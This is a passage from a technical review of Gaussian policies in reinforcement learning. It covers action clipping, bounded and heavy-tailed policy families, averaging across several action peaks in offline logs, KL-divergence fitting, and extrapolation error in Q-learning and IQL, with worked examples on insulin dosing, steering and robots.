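Fujita and Maeda instead treat clipping as part of the environment. If the device executes $u$ whenever the policy samples an action $a$ above $u$, then $Q(s,a)=Q(s,u)$ for all such $a$. The difference in the square brackets is then zero, and the usual estimator is unbiased.

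The two sides are differentiating different objectives. Suppose the reward equals the executed command, the limit is 1, and the policy has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the device could execute any command, the expected reward would equal the mean, so its slope with respect to the mean would be 1. On a device that clips, the slope is 0.5, because raising the mean increases the reward only when the sample is within the limit. The usual estimator gives 0.5 on average, which is half the correct slope for the device without limits but correct for the clipping device the engineer will use.

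Fujita and Maeda's complaint about the usual estimator is that it is noisy. In the same example, samples of 1.2 and 2.0 both lead to a command of 1, but their gradients of log-density with respect to the mean are 0.8 and 4. Their remedy gives every sample at or beyond the upper limit the same gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta\ln\!\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

which here is 1.6. They prove that this leaves the average unchanged and never increases the variance, and *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result with a stronger guarantee. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the executed action. If the designer penalises extreme samples before clipping, the correction applies only to later rewards.

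### Boundary action bias

An unbiased gradient can still drive a policy into its limits. In the example above, the slope is positive wherever the mean lies, so training keeps raising the mean, even after it passes 1. At a mean of 3 the slope is only about 0.00003, so if the reward later favoured a smaller command, the mean would hardly move. Lee and colleagues trained Gaussian policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular online algorithm, and found that the largest means on a simulated running task reached 3 to 5 against a limit of 1.

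They attribute this to a feedback loop. Clipping fills much of the policy's experience with actions at the limits, and training reinforces these actions unless they are clearly harmful. PPO also records the sample before clipping, so it treats 1.5 and 3 as different actions and keeps moving the mean outwards. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) describes a similar loop for a legged robot that rides a skateboard, in which a growing spread produces more out-of-range samples.

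To measure how often policies act near the limits, Lee and colleagues counted actions in the outer 1 per cent at each end of the range. Uniformly random actions would fall there 2 per cent of the time. The Gaussian policies' actions fell there roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the time on five of eight standard tasks, and nearly 50 per cent of the time on tasks with 38 or 61 action dimensions. On two tasks that require precise arm movements, the share fell almost to zero, so training can move policies away from the limits when extreme actions are plainly unsuitable. Fujita and Maeda's correction raised the average score but left the share about as high as before, so noisy gradients can't be the main reason policies use the limits so much.

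Plain truncation reduced the share sharply, but its policies scored worse than those using a clipped Gaussian. Lee and colleagues call the new problem a counter-bias towards interior actions. When the mean is at the limit of 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, half the actions executed by a clipped Gaussian policy are exactly 1, and the average is 0.80. A truncated Gaussian averages 0.60, which is a disadvantage when the task requires full power.

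Their scale-adjusted version shrinks the spread near the limits. For limits of −1 and 1, with the settings they used, it multiplies $\sigma$ by

$$d(\mu)=0.99\sqrt{1-\mu^2}+0.01.$$

A spread of 0.5 stays the same at a mean of 0, falls to 0.22 at 0.9 and to 0.005 at the limit, where the average action is then 0.996. Averaged over the eight standard tasks, the scores were:

| Policy | Initial spread 0.5 | Initial spread 1.0 |
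|---|---|---|
| Scale-adjusted truncated Gaussian | 0.747 | 0.812 |
| Clipped Gaussian, corrected gradient | 0.679 | 0.604 |
| Clipped Gaussian | 0.609 | 0.373 |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.554 | 0.435 |
| Squashed Gaussian | 0.451 | 0.549 |
| Beta | 0.311 | not tested |

These figures exaggerate the differences, because the worst method on each task scores 0 and the best scores 1, however close their raw scores are. On the running task, the scale-adjusted policy's lead over the clipped Gaussian was about 8 per cent of the raw score. At an initial spread of 0.5 it beat the clipped Gaussian on only four of the eight tasks, though at 1.0 it won on seven. It also led on all four high-dimensional tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the performance gaps were not large and that their work did not establish why taking fewer actions at the limits should help.

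The Beta policy's last place in Lee and colleagues' tests conflicts with earlier results. Chou and colleagues reported faster learning and higher scores with a Beta policy than with a Gaussian. In Petrazzini and Antonelo's 2021 experiments with PPO, Beta policies averaged 273.6 points on a simulated moon landing and Gaussian policies 219.0, with five training runs of each. Even in Lee and colleagues' tests, the Beta policy was the best on the humanoid task in the eight-task set. The ranking evidently depends on the task, so the averages alone are not enough to choose a policy family.

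### The case for heavier tails

Bounded policies reduce the probability of extreme actions, but Bedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the Hidden Biases of Policy Mirror Ascent in Continuous Action Spaces*, recommend increasing it. They use "bias" to mean an error that remains in the convergence analysis however long training runs. The error arises because proofs that policy-gradient methods converge usually assume a limit on the size of $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$, but for a Gaussian policy this gradient grows without limit as the action moves away from the mean. The error can be made small only by allowing a very wide range of actions, but physical devices restrict that range.

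Bedi and colleagues instead use the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. With this distribution, the gradient with respect to the centre never exceeds $1/\sigma$. The heavier tails also help a policy explore. In their example, a car can get stuck on a low hill with a small reward and never find the larger reward on a higher hill. Occasional extreme actions help it escape. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that such actions can make training unstable, so they add a stabilising method.

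With action limits of −1 and 1, a Cauchy policy with a centre of 0 and a scale of 0.5 puts 30 per cent of its probability out of range, compared with 4.6 per cent for a Gaussian with the same centre and scale. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where the policy benefits from exploring. A dosing policy trained on hospital records does not explore, so it would have more probability out of range without that benefit.

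The bounded gradient could still help when fitting a policy to a log with outliers. For a policy with mean 1.5 and spread 0.8, a logged insulin change of +5 produces a gradient of 5.5 on a Gaussian's mean, but only 0.54 on a Cauchy's centre. Heavy-tailed q-Gaussians offer similar protection. The engineer would then have to cut off the tails before using the policy.

### Training on a fixed log

Most of this evidence comes from online training, in which the policy collects its own experience. The feedback loop that Lee and colleagues describe requires online training, because each action at the limit has to add to the data from which the policy learns. It can't occur with a fixed log, since the policy's actions are not added to it. Fitting a Gaussian to logged actions by maximum likelihood also can't move the best-fitting mean past a limit, because that mean is an average of actions that were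 all within range.

The tails can still cross the limit. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Gaussian to a target with most of its probability near −0.96 and the rest around −0.72, where the lower limit was −1. The maximum-likelihood fit widened to cover both groups and put 18.8 per cent of its probability out of range. A fit that minimised the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which penalises mismatches in both directions, put only 3.3 per cent out of range. Its reward after clipping was 0.70, compared with 0.38 for the maximum-likelihood fit. The reward in this example peaks sharply at −0.96, which favours the narrower fit. But the effect also occurs outside this toy problem. The paper reports that AWAC, a likelihood-based offline method, put probability below −1 during training on D4RL data.

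The dispute over gradient bias has a different answer when a neural network estimates the Q-values from a log that contains only executed actions. With a limit of 1, the network was never trained on a command of 1.6, so its estimate there is an extrapolation. $Q(s,u)$ and $Q(s,a)$ then differ, as Chou and colleagues assumed. The engineer can prevent this by clipping every sampled action before passing it to the Q-network, both when updating the policy and when estimating the value of the next state. However, clipped samples then provide no gradient through the Q-network, so a mean far outside the limits gets almost no signal to return.

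Fitting an ordinary Gaussian to clipped logs also gives biased estimates. Suppose an old controller drew commands with mean 1 and spread 0.5, and the log stores them after clipping at 1. Half the stored commands are exactly 1. A Gaussian fitted to them has mean 0.80 and spread 0.29, and its samples, once clipped, equal the limit only a quarter of the time. Fujita and Maeda's formula gives a better fit by replacing the log-density of each command stored at the upper limit $u$ with $\ln[1-\Phi((u-\mu)/\sigma)]$, the log-probability that the original sample was at or beyond the limit. With enough data, this recovers the original mean of 1 and spread of 0.5.

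The counter-bias of truncated policies may be milder offline. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the spread did not depend on the state, so a policy could not narrow it only in the states that needed full power. A network that outputs a separate spread for each state can learn to do this from logged data, perhaps without the scale adjustment.

Petrazzini and Antonelo's 2026 driving experiments compared Gaussian and Beta policies trained to copy another driver. After training on 20 drives by the clipped Gaussian driver, the Gaussian copy scored 437 points and the Beta copy 758 when both sampled their actions. After training on drives by a Beta driver, the Gaussian copy scored 137 and the Beta copy 794. Training fitted only the Gaussian's mean and left its spread largely uncontrolled, which may account for much of the gap. When both copies used their means instead, the Beta copy scored higher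 on the first dataset (252 to 171) but lower on the second (567 to 617). Each result comes from a single training run.

Enforcing the action limits does little to stop a Gaussian policy from sampling in unsupported gaps within those limits. In the earlier example of clinicians with two dosing habits, truncating the fitted Gaussian at −1 and +5.5 lowers its off-support rate only from about 50 per cent to 48 per cent.

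## Fitting one Gaussian to several ways of acting

Even within the action limits, a Gaussian policy puts probability on the doses between two dosing habits. This happens because a Gaussian has only one peak, so the policy class is misspecified. Training returns the closest fit in the class, which depends on how the training objective measures misfit.

### Maximum likelihood copies the mean and variance

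Take a single state and let $p(a)$ be the distribution of logged actions there. Maximum likelihood chooses the mean and spread that maximise

$$\mathbb E_p[\ln\pi(a)]=-\ln\sigma-\tfrac12\ln 2\pi-\frac{\mathbb E_p[(a-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to zero gives

$$\mu=\mathbb E_p[a],\qquad \sigma^2=\mathbb E_p[(a-\mu)^2].$$

The best-fitting Gaussian therefore has the same mean and variance as the logged actions. No other feature of the data affects the fit, including the number of peaks. Maximum likelihood is also equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence,

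$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb E_p[\ln p(a)]-\mathbb E_p[\ln\pi(a)],$$

because the first term does not depend on the policy.

Suppose half the drivers approaching an obstacle steer near −0.8 and half near 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A Gaussian fitted to their actions has a mean of 0, so the policy's most likely action is to drive straight at the obstacle. Its variance is $0.8^2+0.05^2=0.6425$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.80. Nearly all the logged actions lie within 0.15 of one of the two peaks, but about 82 per cent of the Gaussian's samples lie farther away, with 58 per cent between the peaks and 24 per cent beyond them.

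The fit is so wide because forward KL heavily penalises any logged action that the policy makes very unlikely. A narrow Gaussian over the right-hand peak would give each left-hand action a log-likelihood of about −510. Widening the Gaussian avoids that penalty, and the objective does not directly penalise probability placed where there are no data.

Bounded policies do only slightly better. If steering commands must lie between −1 and 1, a truncated Gaussian fitted to this log flattens into a uniform distribution, and 70 per cent of its samples are off-support. A squashed Gaussian can have two peaks, but the maximum-likelihood fit puts them too close to the limits, at about ±0.99. As a result, 61 per cent of its samples are off-support.

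### Executing the mean instead of sampling

Engineers often deploy a Gaussian policy by executing its mean. This avoids actions from the tails, but in the steering example the command is then always 0, which no driver in the log chose. The off-support rate therefore rises from 82 to 100 per cent. A network trained on squared error to output a single action has the same problem, because the mean minimises the expected squared error.

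Training on absolute error gives the median action instead of the mean. If 60 per cent of drivers go right, the median is 0.75, which is inside the right-hand peak, while the mean is 0.16. But this remedy fails when the conflict is greatest, with groups of equal size, because every action in the gap then has practically the same absolute error.

A Gaussian's most likely action is its mean, so executing the most likely action instead of the mean doesn't help. It can help with a distribution that has several peaks. In *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a mixture of four Gaussians to estimate the available bandwidth during video calls. Their system searches numerically for the action with the highest density, then lowers the estimate if the density around that peak is broad. Its call quality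 score averaged 67.6 on their test platform, compared with 65.9 for a standard rule-based method. The system also used ten Q-networks and a fallback rule, which may account for part of the gain.

### Weighting good actions more heavily

Many offline methods give more weight to logged actions with high Q-values. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, set out the usual derivation. The method seeks a policy with high Q-values that stays close to the behaviour policy:

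$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\frac1\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big).$$

If the policy could take any shape, the solution would be

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\,e^{\alpha Q(s,a)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This ideal policy has zero density wherever the behaviour policy does. But training then has to approximate it with a Gaussian, usually by minimising the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to the policy. In practice, this means maximising the log-likelihood of the logged actions with weights proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$, a method called weighted regression.

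The averaging problem returns in this last step, because the Gaussian now matches the weighted mean and variance. Researchers adopted weighted regression partly to avoid unseen actions, and Chen and colleagues point out that a single-peaked policy can defeat this purpose. In the steering example, giving more weight to the right-hand peak has the following effect:

| Weight of right-hand to left-hand actions | Mean | Spread | Samples off support |
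|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 77% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 37% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 3.5% |

At a weighting of 9 to 1, even the mean is just outside the right-hand group. A large enough weight removes the other peak, but then small errors in the Q-values determine which actions the policy fits. If both ways round the obstacle are equally good, accurate Q-values leave the weights equal and the policy's mean stays in the middle.

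### Reverse KL settles on one peak

The reverse KL divergence takes its average over the policy's actions instead of the logged ones:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_\pi[\ln\pi(a)-\ln p(a)].$$

Where the data are sparse, $\ln p(a)$ is a large negative number, so every sample in the gap is costly. Ignoring one of the peaks costs little. The two directions therefore rank the candidate policies for the steering example in opposite orders:

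| Gaussian policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples off support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, spread 0.80 | 2.1 | 49 | 82% |
| Mean 0.8, spread 0.05 | 255 | 0.69 | 0.3% |

The reverse KL is 0.69, or $\ln 2$, because the Gaussian covers only half the data. A Gaussian on the left-hand peak would have the same reverse KL, so the starting point of training may determine which peak the policy fits. Adding a Q-value term to the training objective can favour the better peak.

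Reverse KL is harder to use on a log than forward KL, because it needs the density $p(a)$ at actions that the policy proposes, while forward KL needs only samples from $p$, which the log provides. Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) object in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that reverse KL requires cloning the behaviour policy first, and that errors in the clone carry over to the final policy. If the clone is a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood, minimising the reverse KL to it reproduces the wide Gaussian.

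Settling on one peak may be good enough for control, since a driver needs only one way round an obstacle. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this with a surgical robot that had to grasp bowel tissue in an artificial abdomen. The robot had to avoid a sensitive area that had a safe place to grasp on each side. The training data contained 45 demonstrations for each side. A policy that predicted a single action sequence by regression grasped the sensitive area in all 20 trials. Another policy could represent both sides but collapsed to one during training, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. It did not use reverse KL, but it reached the kind of solution that reverse KL favours. A flow policy that kept both sides succeeded in 19 of 20, too small a difference to show that keeping both helped.

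### Action dimensions that move together

A Gaussian can also misfit data with only one peak. For actions with several dimensions, the policy network usually outputs a mean and a spread for each dimension, and the policy treats the dimensions as independent. Such a Gaussian has a diagonal covariance.

In the earlier example, a tray-carrying robot's two arms always receive the same torque. A diagonal Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood has the correct mean of 0 and the correct spread of 0.58 for each arm, but it samples the two torques separately, so they rarely match. Executing the mean is safe in this case because the data cover equal torques of 0 well.

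The direction of the KL also affects how a diagonal Gaussian fits correlated dimensions. Suppose the target is a two-dimensional Gaussian with spread $\sigma$ in each dimension and correlation $\rho$. Fitting with forward KL keeps the full spread $\sigma$, so the policy produces many combinations that are missing from the data. Fitting with reverse KL reduces the spread to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. When $\rho = 0.99$, this is about 14 per cent of $\sigma$, so the policy avoids most of these combinations but loses most of the variety in the data.

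A full covariance matrix solves the problem by representing the correlations. *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a network that builds this matrix from $d(d-1)/2$ extra outputs for $d$ action dimensions. An arm with seven joints needs 21 extra outputs, and the 61-dimensional humanoid mentioned earlier would need 1,830.

The extra outputs needed for a full covariance don't always improve performance. In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) converted two large flow policies for robots, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T, into Gaussian policies. A full covariance matched the distribution of the original policies' actions more closely than a diagonal one. But on 50 simulated household tasks, the converted Xiaomi policy succeeded 57.3 per cent of the time with a full covariance and 57.6 per cent with a diagonal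 one. For GR00T, the figures were 20.3 and 21.9 per cent. A full covariance also doesn't help with the two-peak problem, because the fitted distribution still has only one peak.

### Two demonstrations from 2022

Wang, Hunt and Zhou showed the averaging problem in a bandit task, which has only one state, with two action dimensions. They drew 10,000 actions from four equally common groups, centred at (0, 0.8), (0.8, 0), (0, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0), each with a spread of 0.05. The best Gaussian under the moment-matching rule has mean (0, 0) and a spread of 0.57 in each dimension. About 95 per cent of its samples lie more than 0.15 from every group's centre. The groups are symmetric, so the correlation is zero and a full covariance gives the same fit.

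Several models were first trained only to copy the data, which contained four groups of actions. The Gaussian covered all four with one broad peak in the empty centre. A variational autoencoder captured the groups but put high density between them, and with some random seeds it missed groups. A squashed Gaussian trained with a different measure of mismatch, the maximum mean discrepancy, spread its actions near the boundary. A diffusion model with 50 steps recovered the four groups.

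They then gave each logged action a noisy reward whose average depended on its group, with the bottom group the best. Three earlier offline methods failed to settle on that group. One of them, TD3+BC, adds a copying penalty to the search for high Q-values. With a squared-error penalty, this failure is easy to understand:

$$\mathbb E_p\|a-a_{\text{log}}\|^2=\|a-\mathbb E_p[a_{\text{log}}]\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

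The penalty pulls every action towards the mean of the logged actions, which lies in the empty centre, even though each target is a real action. The diffusion-based method converged on the bottom group. The results are plots of sampled actions instead of scores, and the task has only one state, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much it matters in practice.

Chen and colleagues measured the loss in performance in a task with many states called Bidirectional Car. A car starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward for reaching either one in time. At each step the policy chooses a throttle from −1 to 1. The sign sets the direction, and a larger absolute value makes the car accelerate faster. The best action is always −1 or 1, and a throttle near 0 wastes time. About half the logged trajectories end at each endpoint.

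The experiment also had a good control. The researchers made a second dataset by deleting every trajectory that ended on the left, and then trained each method again. The scores were:

| Method | Both endpoints in the log | Right endpoint only |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' diffusion-based method | 100 | 100 |
| BCQ | 88 | 100 |
| BAIL | 52 | 100 |
| CQL | 42.3 | 100 |
| Decision Transformer | 33.3 | 100 |
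| IQL | 15.7 | 100 |
| AWR | 0 | 96.3 |
| VEM | 0 | 100 |

Deleting about half of the data raised the score of every earlier method. The task was unchanged, so the methods could evidently learn to drive the car but not to choose between two good directions. AWR and IQL both use weighted regression, which weights the two directions about equally when their rewards are equal. BCQ, which uses a variational autoencoder instead of a Gaussian to propose actions, came closest to a perfect score.

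Averaging is unusually harmful in the car task because the midpoint between two excellent actions is to stay still. On standard benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that their method's advantage was mainly incremental, which they attributed to a lack of benchmark tasks with more than one optimal solution.

### How often logged actions have several peaks

Datres and colleagues have since tested whether common datasets contain the conflict that these demonstrations were built to show, by estimating the number of peaks in individual states. For each state, their method finds similar states in other demonstrations, models those states and the actions that follow them jointly, and counts the separate peaks that hold at least 2.5 per cent of the probability. On four artificial datasets with 2, 4, 16 and 16 true peaks, its average counts were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

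Five simulated robot benchmarks averaged between 1.01 and 1.14 peaks per state over the next 10 actions. Earlier work had used several of these benchmarks to test policies designed for multimodal data. The surgical data averaged 1.47 peaks over 10 actions and 2.27 over 30, so the number of peaks also depends on how far ahead the policy plans.

The average number of peaks per state can be low even when an episode includes an important choice. If an episode has 28 decisions and only one offers two distinct options, the average is 1.04 peaks per state, but a Gaussian policy could still fail at that decision in every episode. Datres and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity may be concentrated in initial or branching states.

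By other measures, the number of peaks varies by task. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) grouped states and actions into ten clusters each and checked how often similar states led to the same kind of action. Actions were less consistent in hand-rotation and walking tasks. But clusters this large can put quite different states together, so some of the inconsistency may come from the grouping. *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026) tested trained policies instead of logs, using 1,000 states per task. A policy that could represent several peaks had more than one in 53.8 per cent of states on a humanoid hurdling task and 18.6 per cent on a running task.

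Real logs can be misleading in a similar way. Kai and colleagues used records of Microsoft Teams calls and found that even the actions of a single behaviour policy did not follow a Gaussian, which has one peak. But they combined actions from all network conditions. A policy that always chose a low rate on poor connections and a high rate on good ones would produce two peaks in the combined data but only one in each state. Showing that a Gaussian policy cannot represent the logged behaviour requires comparing actions taken in similar states.

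Missing information can make consistent decisions look inconsistent. Suppose clinicians raise insulin for patients who are about to eat and leave it unchanged for the others, but the record doesn't mention meals. The logged doses then have two peaks for patients who look the same in the record. The average dose may be wrong for both groups, and always choosing one peak will be wrong for one of them. A policy with two peaks would reproduce how often each dose was given, but it would still choose between them without regard to whether the patient was about to eat.

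### Several peaks are not the main reason richer policies do better

Diffusion and flow policies often outperform simpler ones, and researchers have commonly credited their ability to represent action distributions with several peaks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with regression policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same architectures for both. The flow policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that required high precision.

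They also sampled repeatedly from flow policies in deliberately ambiguous states, such as one where a robot could push a T-shaped block equally well from either side. The samples formed one cluster instead of two. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 97 to 95 per cent on the block task, from 99 to 97 on a kitchen task and from 80 to 76 on a tool-hanging task. If those policies had used widely separated peaks, averaging should have lowered the success rates much more.

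Another test by Pan and colleagues is less conclusive. They replaced human demonstrations with data from a policy that always chose the same action in the same state, so no two actions conflicted for the same state. Flow policies trained on the human data succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and regression policies 58 per cent. On the new data, the rates were 72 and 64 per cent. Pan and colleagues emphasise that a gap remains, but it shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Variation in the human demonstrations may therefore explain more of the difference than they allow, although it need not take the form of separate peaks.

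Their alternative explanation is that flow policies benefit from computing an action in several steps, with noise added during training. They built a two-step policy that is also trained with added noise, but outputs a single action instead of learning a distribution. It performed about as well as the flow policies.

The results of Saied and colleagues support the same conclusion. They sampled actions from the Xiaomi and GR00T policies at 300 fixed observations each and found that a single Gaussian with full covariance approximated the samples well. To test whether the remaining difference in shape affected performance, they fitted a Gaussian to fresh samples at every decision and compared it with the original policy on 16 multi-step tasks. For Xiaomi, the Gaussian succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time and the original policy 57.8 per cent. For GR00T, the success rates were 11.7 and 11.9 per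 cent. They tested only the learned policies, so their results do not rule out additional peaks in the human demonstrations.

Sampling around the mean also seemed slightly better than executing the mean alone. When the mean was estimated from the original policy's samples, adding noise raised success from 55.3 to 60.2 per cent for Xiaomi and from 11.3 to 14.7 per cent for GR00T, although the confidence intervals for both gains included zero. Random variation needs a stronger justification in insulin dosing than in a robot that can try again.

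A Gaussian can succeed on data with several strategies partly because a strategy may develop over many decisions. In a constructed example, Saied and colleagues let a point move towards an obstacle by small Gaussian steps. A small random step to the left took the point to a state where the mean also pointed left, and later steps took it further left. Some of the 128 simulated paths passed the obstacle on the left and others on the right, although the policy's action distribution had only one peak in each state. This works when early actions can be small and the state records which way the point has started to go, but not when a single action must commit to one side, as in the steering example.

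Another explanation is that the data are sparse. Pan and colleagues note that covering a $d$-dimensional space with just two points along each dimension takes $2^d$ observations. One version of the block-pushing task has 24 state variables, so it would need about 17 million observations, but its dataset contains only 206 demonstrations. Two demonstrators therefore rarely face nearly identical states, and the network can learn to go left in one state and right in another. But if its mean changes continuously between those states, it must still pass through the gap between left and right. The training data may contain no states in the narrow region where this happens, so a low training error doesn't show that the policy is safe there.

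These robot results don't settle the question for a hospital log, where thousands of patients may pass through similar states and clinicians may follow different protocols. The engineer can use the peak-counting method of Datres and colleagues to list the states in the log where it finds more than one peak, then compute the off-support rate separately for those states, for both the mean and the sampled actions. This would reveal a failure that could be missed in the average over all patients.

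## Training against value errors: in-sample learning, pessimism and penalties

A poorly fitted Gaussian can do more damage when training also estimates Q-values. The estimates depend on actions the policy proposes, and training then moves the policy towards actions with high estimates. The policy may propose a dose only because a bell curve has to cover the gap between two habits, but a high estimate can then make that dose its most likely one.

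### How a stray action becomes the preferred one

The Q-value update adds the logged reward to the discounted value of a next action drawn from the policy. In the insulin example with two dosing habits, about half of these next actions are off-support doses, whose values the Q-network can only estimate from other doses. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

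These guesses can be too high or too low, but maximising selects the ones that are too high. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.065. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.1 on average. With 100 actions, this average error rises to 0.16.

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy only to copy logged actions. They varied how many actions it proposed in each state, keeping everything else fixed, and the robot executed the proposal with the highest Q-value. On a simulated task with two cubes, the success rate was 5 per cent with one proposal, 77 per cent with four and 62 per cent with 32. The decline from four to 32 suggests that the Q-values were less accurate for rarer proposals, because errors of equal size on every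 action would slow the gains from extra proposals but not normally reverse them. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation that more proposals include more off-support actions.

Errors also accumulate, because each Q-value becomes part of the target for an earlier one. If the next action's value is overestimated by a further 0.1 at every update and the discount factor is 0.99, the total inflation approaches

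$$0.1\,(0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+\dots)=\frac{0.1\times0.99}{1-0.99}=9.9.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1, that inflation equals the total reward from about ten perfect decisions. Short episodes limit it. In an infusion with 28 decisions, the inflation at the first decision is about 2.4. The harm comes from uneven inflation, which favours actions that lead to poorly covered states. Inflating every action equally would leave their ranking unchanged.

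Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give the general form. If $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ updates and $\delta_k$ is the new error made at update $k$, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Training never directly reduces $\delta_k$ for actions missing from the log. Soft actor-critic trained on expert data from a simulated running task produced a policy with negative actual returns, while its Q-values were very large and positive. Adding more expert data did not close the gap.

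Fujimoto and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of DDPG, an online algorithm, on the same data at the same time. The first copy controlled the robot and collected the data, and the second only learned from it. The second copy did worse in every trial. Only the first could try the actions it had overvalued and correct its estimates of them. In another test, they trained the algorithm on a million steps of expert data. It soon learned to choose actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

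### In-sample learning

One defence is to estimate values only from logged actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, do this with two networks: the usual $Q(s,a)$, and $V(s)$, which estimates how good a state is if the next action is one of the better logged ones. Their method, IQL, minimises

$$L_V=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2\Big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

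$$L_Q=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the log. Neither formula needs an action from the policy. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. A larger $\tau$ penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high, so $V$ rises towards the value of the best logged action. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that it reaches the maximum over the supported actions as $\tau$ approaches 1.

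IQL trains a separate $V$ network to avoid overvaluing actions that turned out well by chance. A poor dose is sometimes followed by a good glucose reading, and applying the asymmetric loss directly to $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ would give such lucky outcomes too much weight. IQL averages over outcomes when it fits $Q$, and uses the asymmetric loss only to compare actions when it fits $V$.

The weakness of this approach is that good actions may be rare. Suppose a share $p$ of the logged actions in a state are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Minimising $L_V$ gives

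$$V=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

With $\tau=0.9$, $V$ is 0.9 if half the actions are good but only 0.08 if 1 per cent are. Increasing $\tau$ to 0.99 raises the 0.08 to 0.5. But $V$ then depends heavily on the few highest estimates, and some of these are too high by mistake, even though every action is in the log. To counter this, Kostrikov and colleagues use the lower of two Q-networks' estimates.

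On a puzzle task, IQL succeeded 28 per cent of the time, while ordinary Q-learning combined with Lin and colleagues' proposal method reached 87 per cent. Most of this gap came from the way IQL's values were turned into a policy, since using the proposal method with IQL's Q-values gave 84 per cent. Lin and colleagues blame IQL's low success rate on the underweighting of rare good actions, but this result doesn't support that explanation, and IQL's values also beat those from ordinary Q-learning in four of the six environments.

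### Extracting a Gaussian from in-sample values

IQL learns values without a policy, so Kostrikov and colleagues add a step that produces one by weighted regression. The weights are $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where a larger $\beta$ favours high-value actions more strongly. This step also evaluates only logged actions, but a Gaussian fitted this way still averages over separate habits in the data.

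The problem remains even if every Q-value is exact. Suppose that in the insulin example, raising the rate is worth 1 more than leaving it alone, and $\beta=3$. Doses near +3 then get $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight of doses near 0. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 2.86 and a standard deviation of 0.70, and 28 per cent of its samples are off-support. $V(s)$ estimates the return if the next dose is one of the better logged ones. The deployed Gaussian often gives a different dose, so even accurate in-sample values can overstate its return.

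IQL's low score on the car task with two equally good directions shows how much this can hurt performance. Broader benchmarks give weaker evidence of the same problem. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 50 simulated tasks for IQL with a Gaussian policy and for IFQL, a variant that chooses among proposals from a flow policy. IFQL did better in seven of the ten groups of tasks, with an average success rate of 23 per cent against IQL's 18. The two methods differ in both policy family and how they choose actions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the Gaussian.

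*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes another way to extract a policy, which searches for actions with high Q-values while a cloning term keeps the policy close to the logged actions. This can favour a single peak, but it evaluates the policy's own actions, which reintroduces extrapolation error. The errors can't accumulate, because IQL's value updates never use the policy. With either method, the engineer should measure the extracted policy's off-support rate, since training the values in-sample is only weak evidence that the rate is low.

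### Pessimism about untried actions

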